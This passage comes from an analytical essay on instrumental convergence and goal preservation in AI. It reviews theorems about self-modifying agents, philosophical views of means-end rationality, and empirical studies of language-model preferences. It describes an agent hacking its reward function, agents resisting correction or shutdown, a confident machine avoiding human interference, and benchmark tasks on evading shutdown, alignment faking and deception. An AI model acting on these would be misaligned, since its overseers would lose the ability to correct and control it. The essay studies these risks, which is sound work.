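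The timing problem doesn't correspond exactly to either column of the table. On Southan and colleagues' view, a machine could look far ahead and see that it will make no paperclips tomorrow, but treat this as irrelevant because it won't want any then. They don't need to assume, as some critics have thought, that the machine scores the future by later values or that it looks only at today, when it makes 10 paperclips in any case. We can represent their view by counting the paperclips that the machine fails to make *while it wants them*. It misses none whether it keeps its goal or switches to cakes, so by this count it has no reason to prefer either option.

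A machine designed to minimize its failures to achieve its goals would give up any goal it expected to fall short of. Suppose it aims to make 10 paperclips tomorrow but has only enough wire for seven. It will miss three if it keeps the goal and none if it drops it. Southan and colleagues don't propose building such a machine. They claim only that means-end rationality doesn't forbid dropping a goal. But the example shows that not failing at your goals is different from trying to achieve them.

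People often do something similar to scoring by later values, though it may seem perverse when the alternative is a goal that anything would satisfy. A woman of 25 may save for her retirement without knowing what she will enjoy at 70. If she hates gardening now but expects to love it later, she may sensibly choose a pension that would pay for a garden. We could say that she is still using present values, because she now wants her later wishes to come true, whatever they are. But if we count that as a present value, judging the future by present values no longer guarantees that she will protect her other goals. For example, a machine whose present goal was to get whatever it would want later might accept a switch to cakes.

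### Three machines that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns the argument for goal preservation into theorems. In its model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time. The paper compares three agents, which differ in how they score the future and in whether they anticipate the effects of changing themselves.

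| Agent | Values it uses to score the future | Who it expects to make later choices | What happens to its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Its present ones | Its changed self | It keeps acting on it |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | Its present self | It may change it without seeing the harm |
| Hedonistic | Those it will have at the time | Either | It replaces it with one that is easy to satisfy |

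The ignorant agent doesn't realize that changing itself will affect what it does later. In the paperclip example, it expects to make 10 paperclips tomorrow even if it switches to cakes, so it scores both options at 20 and may choose either. It judges the future entirely by its present goal but can still lose that goal by accident. Everitt and colleagues add that it might damage its own circuitry for the same reason.

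The hedonistic agent changes its goal because the change raises its score. In their example, the designers of a chess program reward it for good play, but it finds a bug in the text interface where it enters moves. It can type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. If each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, its total is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and no other policy can score higher. Playing chess without using the bug, at an average of 0.6 per step, would total only 6.

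This agent could still be dangerous after giving up chess. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and it might be hard to stop. In a milder case, it wouldn't mind being switched off. Everitt and colleagues leave open when each would happen. An agent can therefore fail to preserve its original goal and still have survival as an instrumental goal.

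The realistic agent understands that a version of itself that always received the maximum would have no reason to win at chess. That future is poor by its present goal, so it doesn't type the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it gives itself will choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. To see why, suppose it considered a policy that would act badly after some possible observation. Its present policy would do better after that observation and at least as well after every other. Since the agent gives every observation some chance, keeping the present policy has a higher expected value.

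Bill Hibbard earlier proved that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers *all* optimal policies, including those that choose at random between equally good options. It still allows harmless changes, such as replacing slow code with faster code that makes the same choices.

The theorem also helps explain Bostrom's four exceptions, because its assumptions exclude them all. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself, so nobody can reward it for changing its goals or punish it for keeping them. They also assume that its utility doesn't depend on such changes, so it can't want to become compassionate, or want its future goals satisfied whatever they turn out to be. And the model doesn't include the resources needed to store a complicated goal. Under these assumptions, a new goal can affect only the agent's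 later choices, which is the case where goal preservation is easiest to prove.

From this, Everitt and colleagues conclude that Omohundro's drive to preserve goals will be effective only if the agent can anticipate the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Their result depends on how the agent evaluates its options, so it doesn't follow from means-end rationality if that is only skill at finding means. One consequence of the result is that realistic agents do well by their original goals, which they call "nearly tautological" because these agents choose their policies by those goals.

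Even the realistic agent may not do what its designers want. If they gave it the wrong goal, it will resist when they try to correct it, for the same reason that it doesn't type the command. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned about human values, it will prefer to stop learning, because its present function gives it no reason to want a different one. The agent could also keep its goal of receiving a high reward without trying to win at chess, since the theorem doesn't rule out its tampering with the chess program so that it sends a high reward for losing.

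### How much depends on the word "goal"

Some critics suspect that the timing problem is only a dispute about words. Southan and colleagues treat a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about and can stop intending. The commentary on Totschnig notes that he appears to use "goal" and "utility function" interchangeably, so that a goal is whatever the agent uses to score outcomes. If a paperclip-maximizing agent uses its present function to score the whole future, then a change of goal that leads to fewer paperclips is a loss by definition. Critics who use "goal" this way are baffled that anyone could think the agent had no reason to avoid the change.

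A common example of an agent protecting its goals is Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that they will if he takes it. Southan and colleagues can answer that Gandhi may have moral reasons to refuse, and that an egoist may protect his selfishness because his wellbeing depends on it, but that a machine might have neither moral beliefs nor wellbeing, and Bostrom's thesis is supposed to apply to it too. We can't assume a machine has Gandhi's reasons, but Gandhi doesn't need a belief about morality to refuse the pill. He only needs to prefer that there be fewer murders, even in futures where he would no longer mind them, and a machine could have the same kind of preference about paperclips.

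Both sides agree that a machine that switches from paperclips to cakes will make fewer paperclips and won't regret the loss afterwards. Whether it abandoned a goal or never fully had one is mostly a question of wording. The dispute over whether the switch is "irrational" is also partly about wording, but the example of the will suggests that ordinary means-end rationality is less permissive than Southan and colleagues suppose.

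Whether the machine switches goals is a question of fact, not of definition. A car's navigation system finds good routes to any destination, and when the driver enters a new destination, it plans a new route. It doesn't try to keep the old destination, because it never compares the future in which the driver changes her mind with the future in which she doesn't. Suppose another system predicted what the driver would do, could lock its own screen, and chose whatever was most likely to get the car to its current destination. It would lock the screen as soon as it predicted that she would change her mind. Both systems are good at finding ways to reach their destinations.

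We could test which kind of machine we have by offering to let it make 11 paperclips today instead of 10 if it agrees to want cakes tomorrow.

| What the machine maximizes | Keep its goal | Take the bribe | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips over both days | 10 + 10 = 20 | 11 + 0 = 11 | Keeps its goal |
| Paperclips today | 10 | 11 | Takes the bribe |
| Each day's score by the goal it has that day | 10 + 10 = 20 | 11 + 10 = 21 | Takes the bribe |

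All three machines choose the option with the highest score, but only the first behaves as Bostrom predicts. A defender of goal preservation may still expect advanced AI systems to resemble the first. People mostly care about the future in this way, and developers want systems that can finish long projects. But developers also want to give a system new tasks, and they may be able to build one that works steadily on each task without valuing its completion after they have cancelled it. An argument from what developers are likely to build could justify the prediction for those systems, but it wouldn't cover every rational agent, which Bostrom's argument was meant to do.

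## Whether a rational agent can also assess its ends

People sometimes drop a goal because they decide it wasn't worth having. The ability to assess goals in this way belongs to ends-rationality and isn't part of means-end rationality. If rationality required it, a machine devoted to making paperclips might not count as rational, and an argument about rational agents might not apply to it.

Derek Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays shows that someone can plan well and still have ends that are far from sensible. In the passage Bostrom quotes, the man minds pain on a Tuesday as much as anyone does while it is happening. Beforehand, though, he would rather face agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on a Wednesday, and nothing explains this preference.

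Suppose he needs a tooth out. The dentist can do it on Wednesday with an anaesthetic, which will leave him slightly sore, or on Tuesday without one. He chooses Tuesday and books early. He also foresees that he will wake up on Tuesday horrified and try to cancel, so he asks a friend to drag him there. This is excellent planning by the preferences he has on Monday. If he is irrational, as Parfit thought, the fault must lie in what he cares about.

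Bostrom takes no side on whether the man is irrational, but he extends the point to morality. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand and act on, he argues, a machine could plan impeccably while lacking the faculty it needs to understand them.

### Whether means need worthwhile ends

Some philosophers doubt that means-end rationality can stand on its own in this way. Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997) that reason can't require us to pursue the means to our ends unless it also requires us to have some particular ends.

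Imagine someone who intends to learn the violin but finds practising dull. If nothing counts in favour of his goal except that he has it, he can give it up whenever practising bores him. He therefore seems to be required to practise only if he has some reason to keep the goal. Korsgaard traces the authority of means-end reasoning to the agent's autonomy, or capacity to govern itself, which she also takes to be the source of moral requirements.

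Korsgaard's lecture *The Myth of Egoism* (1999) bears more directly on AI, because it concerns maximization. Many economists and some philosophers hold both that reason requires only that we take the means to our ends and that a rational person maximizes the satisfaction of her own desires. Korsgaard argues that these views are incompatible. A rule about means doesn't specify any ends, so it can't require someone to prefer the greatest total satisfaction to a particular thing she wants. Achieving that total may mean sacrificing some of her desires completely, so it isn't just all of them added together. An addict wants heroin, and he may also want many things that he will lose by taking it. Anyone who says that he doesn't "really" want the heroin is relying on a view about what it is rational to want. Korsgaard concludes that maximum satisfaction is "a substantive conception of the good".

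If Korsgaard is right, moving from "this agent takes the means to its goals" to "this agent maximizes" adds an assumption. The addition is small for a machine that wants only paperclips, since it has no other desires to sacrifice, but larger for an agent whose desires conflict. Decision theorists can reply that a utility function records the agent's preferences after it has weighed its desires, and doesn't give it the extra goal of being satisfied. Korsgaard distrusts the word "preference" because it can mean either how strongly a person wants things or how that person has reason to rank them. But to predict what a machine will do, we need only the ranking it acts on.

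Korsgaard also distinguishes predictions from requirements, which people must be able to fail to meet by their own lights. Some people think the rule about means only predicts that people will be motivated to do something once they are shown that it will get them what they want. Korsgaard argues that "you ought to see a dentist" would then be like saying that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If he isn't home, the prediction was wrong, but he hasn't violated a principle of reason. We might also be able to predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when someone criticizes them, but nobody thinks that reason requires this.

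This is a serious objection to a theory of what reason requires. It weakens Bostrom's argument only a little, because he wants to predict what machines will do and so needs only the "ought" we use about the man on his way home. But this means he can't support his prediction by appealing to the authority of reason.

Korsgaard's argument has critics. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, denies that choosing an end commits an agent to a principle that justifies it. People can cleverly pursue ends they don't endorse, as when someone who believes she should give up smoking shows great ingenuity in finding cigarettes at midnight. Stephen Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, denies that reason contains any norm independent of desire, even the norm of taking the means to one's ends. He is responding to the claim that anyone who accepts that norm has no principled ground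 for rejecting others. He argues that agents must be able to violate such a norm and that we must be able to reasonably expect them to follow it, and he finds no version that meets both conditions.

### A doubt about instrumental rationality itself

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, also denies a distinct norm for means and ends, but he believes in reasons that come from what is valuable and don't depend on our desires. A would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to buy poison by deciding to kill someone. Annabel, who cares only about her career, has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old even though feeding the child isn't one of her ends. In general, if we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have a reason to follow any one of the plans that would make it possible, whether or not doing that thing is our goal.

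Raz's view conflicts with the first premise of Sharadin's version of Bostrom's argument, which says that agents have an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of their goals. For Raz, a worthless goal gives a machine no reason to gather resources. So anyone who states the convergence argument in terms of reasons presupposes a contested theory. But the machine might gather the resources anyway, and a defender can restate the argument in terms of what it will do.

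Raz's principle has strange results too. John Broome imagined someone with a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. She could do so by eating the lunch in front of her or by killing herself, so the principle seems to give her a reason to kill herself. Raz's reply to his critics, *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), allows that there may be such a reason, but one so weak that we wouldn't normally mention it.

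Raz still has to explain why it seems irrational to neglect the means to one's ends. If a woman has decided to buy a car, knows that she must make an offer, and never intends to make one, something has gone wrong with her even if the car is a bad buy. Raz thinks a general capacity has failed, such as strength of will or the ability to stop dithering. Weakness of will can stop a teacher who cares about teaching well from commenting on his students' essays. It can also stop a teacher who believes he should care about teaching from coming to care about it. Both teachers fall short of the same standard, so there is no need for a separate standard for means.

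In *Comment on Raz*, Wallace agrees that taking the means to one's ends is part of functioning well as an agent, but thinks this doesn't explain the full force of the requirement to do so. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz's objections turned out to be special cases of a wider worry about whether we have any reason to be coherent.

Raz's remarks about animals matter most for machines. He accepts that many animals have ends, consider alternatives, and try again when they fail, although they can't reason about which ends to have. He thinks the ability to reason about ends changes how these simpler abilities work, so people don't just have the animals' skill plus a separate ability to assess ends. People get hungry as foxes do, but they can decide to fast. He argues that in creatures that can reason about ends, reasoning about means is just one part of their general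 rational functioning.

The fox shows that an agent can pursue ends without being able to assess them, at least when its ends are simple. Raz gives some reason to doubt that this holds for an agent with much richer thoughts, but he is generalizing from people, who have both abilities. A machine might plan better than any person and still be unable to assess its ends.

### Why a machine would stop at the plug

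Müller and Cannon accept that a machine like this could do great damage, but they deny that anyone has soundly argued that it would threaten humanity's existence. They argue that the case for catastrophe combines two claims that use different notions of intelligence. The claim that machines will surpass people in virtually every domain and escape their control uses a broad notion, while the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal uses a narrow one, skill in reaching a given goal. They think both claims are true on these readings but can't be combined into a valid argument.

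Müller and Cannon also use this point against convergence itself. A chess program considers only moves on the board, but Omohundro's chess robot also considers its power supply, so it must be able to step back from the game and notice what else is relevant. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. A foot soldier looks for the best way to carry out an order, while a general may decide that a battle isn't worth winning. An adult playing chess with a small child may realize that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can step back far enough to consider its power supply wouldn't step back a little further and ask whether winning matters.

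To illustrate this, they imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The table lists some of the thoughts that, in their view, the standard argument treats as available or unavailable to this improved program.

| Available | Unavailable |
|---|---|
| I can win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank | It is more honourable to win by playing better |
| I can't win if I am turned off | Some things are more important than my winning |
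| Dominating the world would improve my chances | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights |

They find the line between the columns arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent machine could consider all these thoughts, but that considering a claim is different from concluding that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, to a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. Good reasoning will therefore lead it to deny that killing everyone has negative utility if its number of wins stays the same.

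Häggström adds that if a paperclip maximizer considered whether to care about ecosystems instead, it would judge the change by its present goal, and so would usually keep that goal.

This suggests that the line between the columns isn't arbitrary. A search for everything that affects the chance of winning will find the plug, because pulling it out ends the game. The search needn't cover whether winning is worthwhile, since that makes no difference to who wins. It may well cover some of the facts in the right-hand column. A machine that planned to dominate the world would have to know that people would suffer, if only to predict how they would resist, but it could know this without minding.

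The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a true paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer takes for granted that the machine judges everything by its present goal. Häggström now concedes that the answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of the relevant kind.

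Häggström also says his argument would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and any such agent that learned them would act on them. He is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, but he doesn't rule it out. Müller and Cannon reply to such scepticism that a defender who relies on moral insight without moral motivation, or on the view that no goal is better than any other, should say so and argue for it. That is fair, but a defender need only claim that some very capable machines could have moral insight and remain unmoved by it, not that such insight *never* motivates.

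Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea that an agent's goal may shift as the agent reflects, and that we can ask where it could settle. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only on the goal that morality prescribes under the Tall Order. There may also be an intermediate number of stable goals. Reflection would then rule out some strange goals but not others, and designers would need to start a machine near a good stable goal.

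### Machines that judge their own ends

*Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks 2023) recommends that developers try to build machines that assess their ends, instead of waiting to see whether intelligence produces this ability. It starts from a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who objects to machines that optimize a fixed objective because people can rarely specify precisely enough what they want. Russell would have machines pursue *our* objectives while remaining uncertain what they are, which would give the machines an incentive to ask us and to let us switch them off.

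Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement but doesn't go far enough, because people sometimes want things that aren't good. The two want machines to respond to reasons for adopting one end over another. They say that a machine that doesn't do what it has good reason to do, however sophisticated, "isn't really an intelligent machine", though they don't claim that machines could be free in Kant's sense.

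Bostrom could accept their use of "rational". Their proposal to build machines that assess their own ends even supports his claim about what is possible, since it would be unnecessary if every capable machine did this anyway. The proposal is more useful as advice to developers than as an objection to the convergence thesis.

Even as advice, it leaves a problem about control. Suppose a machine values its plan at 10 if the plan is good and −10 if it is bad, and values stopping at 0. It can act without asking, or it can ask people who judge plans correctly 95% of the time and will stop it if they think the plan is bad.

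| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Expected value of acting without asking | Expected value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

An unsure machine does better by asking, while a confident one does better, by its own estimate, if people never get the chance to stop it. Wright and Sparks argue that responsiveness to reasons would explain what kind of uncertainty an intelligent machine needs. But a machine that judges ends for itself could become very confident in its judgement. It would then have the usual incentive to avoid interference, and whether that was disastrous would depend on whether its judgement was right.

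### Values that rule out some means

An agent can also refuse dangerous means without assessing its ends, if it has other values that count against those means. Thorstad illustrates this with someone who could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank. The example doesn't require a richer theory of reason, since an ordinary maximizer can care about both money and fairness. To argue that a machine would cause a catastrophe, we have to show that it would care so little about people, or so much about something else, that it would be willing to disempower humanity.

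Thorstad observes that a slight error in an agent's values wouldn't be enough to make it dangerous. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would have a goal people didn't want it to have, and so would be misaligned, but it would hardly be dangerous. He describes two more serious errors. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives human disempowerment much too little negative value. In "rapid swamping", it could achieve so much of some other goal that the gain outweighs the harm of disempowering people.

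Suppose a machine gets one unit of utility per unit of output and could produce more by seizing resources in a way that harms people.

| How the machine treats the harm | If it would gain 100 units | If it would gain 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| It subtracts 50 | Seizes the resources | Seizes the resources |
| It subtracts 1,000 | Refuses | Seizes the resources |
| It never uses harmful means | Refuses | Refuses |

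The machine in the middle row behaves well until the stakes rise. This is a reason not to be too reassured by people who won't rob banks, since few of them have ever had the chance to gain much by it. But higher stakes change the machine's behavior only because it values output without limit. If no amount of extra output could be worth more than 900 units to it, it would refuse at any stakes.

The machine in the bottom row is closer to a person guided by her virtues. An honest person doesn't usually think of honesty as a quantity to maximize. If she did, she would tell one lie to prevent five, and she might want enough power to police what everyone else says. Convergence would then apply to honesty as it does to paperclips. A person who is honest in her own dealings won't tell the lie, and her honesty gives her no motive to control other people.

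An honest agent will still save money and look after her health, because these help with most of what she wants to do and she can do them honestly. So we should expect some convergence among virtuous agents too, limited to the means that their virtues allow. Self-preservation is harder to predict. If she wants to secure her *future* honesty, she may resist attempts to change her character. If she only aims to act honestly now, she has less reason to resist, and in either case she won't resist by lying.

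A machine with a rule against certain means could still look for ways around the rule, as the trading system in an earlier example could prevent anyone from sending an order to stop. We wouldn't call a person honest if she avoided lies but misled people with carefully chosen truths. To give a machine the virtue of honesty and not just a rule against lying, developers would have to get it to recognize and avoid new kinds of dishonesty. Such an agent is consistent with theories of rational choice, but those theories don't cover how to train one.

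### What deserves the name and what will happen

Bostrom's general reply to these critics is that he is asking what systems will do, whether or not they deserve to be called rational. This works against anyone who argues only that a paperclip maximizer would be irrational. Parfit's man, for example, will go to the dentist on Tuesday even if philosophers call him irrational. The reply also works against Korsgaard and Raz, if we treat them as critics of the forecast, because they are writing about what agents have reason to do.

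The reply works only if a capable system can lack ends-rationality. Ruthless people who plan well are some evidence that this is possible, although most ruthless people can probably question their ends and don't. To show that it is impossible, a critic would need something as strong as the Tall Order.

But showing that a system could lack ends-rationality gives us no reason to expect that it will. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim that hostile goals are possible and then rely on a stronger claim about how likely they are. Bostrom says that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. This is a claim about engineering, and it is most plausible if programmers write the goal themselves. He also says that a machine copied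 from a human brain might inherit human motivations, which could include the habit of questioning them. So on his account, whether a system lacks ends-rationality depends on how people build it.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible but argues that competition would make one unlikely to last. The machine would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its understanding of physics improved, and it would have to defend a goal it knew was an accident of its training. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would have to do neither. The post cites how a human urge to explore the next valley grew into the study of the cosmos.

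One possible reply is that a paperclip maximizer will pursue intelligence just as hard for the sake of paperclips, and remembering what a paperclip is may be only a tiny burden. The maximizer might also defeat its rivals before the burden mattered, a possibility that the post calls "the real crux". One commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence so strongly, since ants do very well without much of it.

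Even if the post is right about competition, it gives no reason to worry less about agents seeking power. It predicts that the winners would value intelligence and open options as final goals, so they would seek some of the things on Bostrom's list for their own sake. Those things would also still be useful to an agent with better ends. A machine that decided, after careful reflection, that curing disease was worth more than making paperclips would still want laboratories and have a reason to keep running until it had finished.

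## How far current AI systems fit the model of a goal-directed agent

In an argument about a paperclip machine, we can stipulate what the machine wants, but researchers have to test a large language model to find out whether it has goals of its own. These models, which underlie today's AI assistants and agents, first learn to predict human text, and developers then train them to answer questions, follow instructions and use tools.

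If being a "rational agent" is a matter of definition, a system should meet at least three conditions to count as one. Its preferences should stay much the same when a question is reworded, its behaviour should follow from those preferences, and it should change its means when its goal changes. For example, a commuter who takes a certain bus because it goes to her office will take a different one when she changes jobs, but someone acting from habit may still take the old one.

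Skill alone doesn't make a model goal-directed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a given goal, inferring those abilities from smaller subtasks. For example, a model might be able to measure a block accurately by averaging many readings. If it takes only one reading when asked to build the tallest possible tower, it isn't fully using that ability for the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's actions with the best policy for a goal, changes the environment to see whether the behaviour persists, and examines the model's internal activity.

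### Rankings from forced choices

The best-known evidence for stable preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025). Mazeika, Yin and colleagues drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which outcome they would prefer. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

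They then fitted a utility model to the answers. It gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and predicts how often the language model will choose *x* over *y*:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. If *x* averages one unit more than *y* and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. A good fit means a single ranking, with some noise, accounts for most of the choices.

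As models became larger, the fit improved and circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, became rarer. Choosing at random between each pair of three outcomes would produce a circle 25% of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility.

Some of Mazeika and colleagues' results bear on instrumental convergence. They wrote 20 scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad ending. In larger models, the utility of a starting situation was closer to what its likely endings would justify, as if the model valued it as a means. Larger models also ranked futures lower if their own strong preferences had reversed in them, which resembles the goal preservation Bostrom predicted. But aversion to gaining power by coercion increased with model size,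 and the models' moderate preference for other kinds of power didn't.

These answers are clearly not random, but a questionnaire can't establish that the preferences it finds guide the models' behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't indicate that present models actively resist changes to their values. Imitation could also produce a consistent ranking, since human writing consistently treats a cure for a disease as better than a debt. The models' rankings became more alike as the models grew, which the researchers suspect is due to overlapping training text. A preference learned from text could still guide behaviour, as preferences that people pick up from their parents do.

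### Better versions of the same option

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test, and think it better to test whether the preferences extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a forest protection law to a new museum should still prefer the law if it is changed to protect the forest better.

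The model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote seven versions of each outcome taken from the *Utility Engineering* list, from least to most desirable. After checks by people and another model, 100 of these "ladders" remained. The models being tested then chose between each version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passes for a given ladder and statement if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

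Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. Yet when models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. So a model may agree that the fifth version of the law is better than the fourth and still choose the fourth over the museum more often. Preferential gaps don't justify this pattern, because an agent with no preference between the law and the museum may be unmoved by a small improvement in the law, but the improvement shouldn't make it less likely to choose the law.

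The test is strict, however, because one small dip at any of a ladder's six steps counts as a failure. If every step had an independent one-in-twelve chance of a dip, a model would pass only about 59% of the time. A version's position on its ladder also helped predict choices the researchers had held back, so the models were responding to the improvements. The results are therefore strong evidence against exact maximization but much weaker evidence against approximate maximization, in which an agent can overlook small differences.

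Ajayi and colleagues also dispute the claim that consistency grows with scale. The table gives pass rates for the models they tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
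| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The full GPT-5.4 does worse than the smaller Mini in both columns. But three models from one family are weak evidence about scale, especially since developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Reasoning helped every model here except GLM-4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 may have had an advantage because it wrote the ladders.

Pass rates were lowest for outcomes about religion and personal freedom and highest for those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. If so, a model may have fairly settled preferences about some things and no real preferences about others.

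### The same choice in a different task

People usually give a model a task rather than ask for its preferences in the abstract. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, therefore asked five models to make the same choices between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The 50 outcomes included deaths averted, sums of money, and the AI's own shutdown.

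The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between tasks. The correlation between the rankings from two tasks averaged 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks, and for the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate at which models traded one against the other was 2.47 times the smallest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, but in none when it was a news article.

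Rewording a question had less effect than changing the task. In a related test in which models compared countries, changing the task significantly altered the answers of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30. Trhlik and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model also describes preferences that shift with who asks and how, though only in a narrow set of questions about the model's welfare.

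An expected utility maximizer might trade money for lives at different rates in different circumstances, but not because it is writing for a different audience. But the models may have chosen what suited the article, whatever their own preferences were. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate a change in preferences from a change in the model's prediction of what the user expects. Either way, a ranking from one setting is a poor guide to fine trade-offs in another.

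*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation, that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones at different times. Its combined answers can then be circular, just as a company board's votes can be even when each member has consistent preferences. This would matter for convergence because an agent needs only one ranking to guide it through a long task, and a model that is inconsistent across thousands of separate conversations could still be consistent within each one.

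Models' time preferences are also less settled than they first appeared. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models discounted future money in a regular pattern similar to people's, but they excluded from the main analysis any model whose answers didn't form a consistent curve. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave Qwen3 models a standard questionnaire about smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. A closer search for the point at which each model would switch found an extreme and inconsistent bias towards the present. The theorems about power-seeking depend heavily on patience, and we can't assume that these models have the stable time preferences the theorems describe. But choices about hypothetical money may reveal little about how a model plans its work.

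### Whether models work for what they prefer

A preference that never affects behaviour can't make a machine seek resources. Mazeika and colleagues looked for an effect by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. For the largest models, the answer was the model's highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Open answers are closer to behaviour than choices between "A" and "B", but they are still only stated choices.

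In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first worked out how seven models ranked various outcomes, and these rankings predicted about 94% of the choices they had held back. Then they asked each model to enter a competition by writing essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high, such as saving a thousand people of a nationality it favoured, or low. A panel of three other models, which weren't told what was at stake, then picked the better of two entries.

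| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for extra effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the models' work (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). A plea for effort did improve the work, so the models had unused ability. They didn't use it for outcomes they had ranked highly, and so fell short of the standard that an agent uses its abilities for its goals.

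This is good evidence that a stated preference need not be a motive, but a model could have motives and still make no extra effort. A surgeon may operate with equal care on patients she likes and patients she dislikes. Developers train models to do good work for everyone, and a model may also not treat any sponsor as real. The drop in quality for harmful causes shows that stakes can affect a model's work, although training to avoid harm could explain the drop without any general concern for outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models of the time, and they mention that Katarina Slama and colleagues found that preferences did predict which charities models recommended and which requests they refused.

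*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in games. It used models' answers to predict their choices in the final round. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would take for themselves. Short-sighted planning can't explain these errors, since the models had no later rounds to plan for.

### Asking models about shutdown and deception

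Other researchers look for the intermediate goals on Bostrom's list without measuring preferences first. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark by Yufei He and colleagues (2025), contains 76 tasks of six types: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deceiving people. A second AI model scores each response from 0 to 1 according to how clearly it contains the behaviour. The "instrumental rate" is the share of responses that score at least 0.5.

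Some of the benchmark's prompts come close to asking for the behaviour they test for. In one task, the model is organizing a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and the prompt asks it to include any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". In another, it has to report a delay to a boss who cares only about results and may replace it. A model could give a positive response because it is following these hints, or because it was trained on many stories about scheming machines. The benchmark also records only what a model writes, and a model that describes a way to avoid shutdown might never carry it out.

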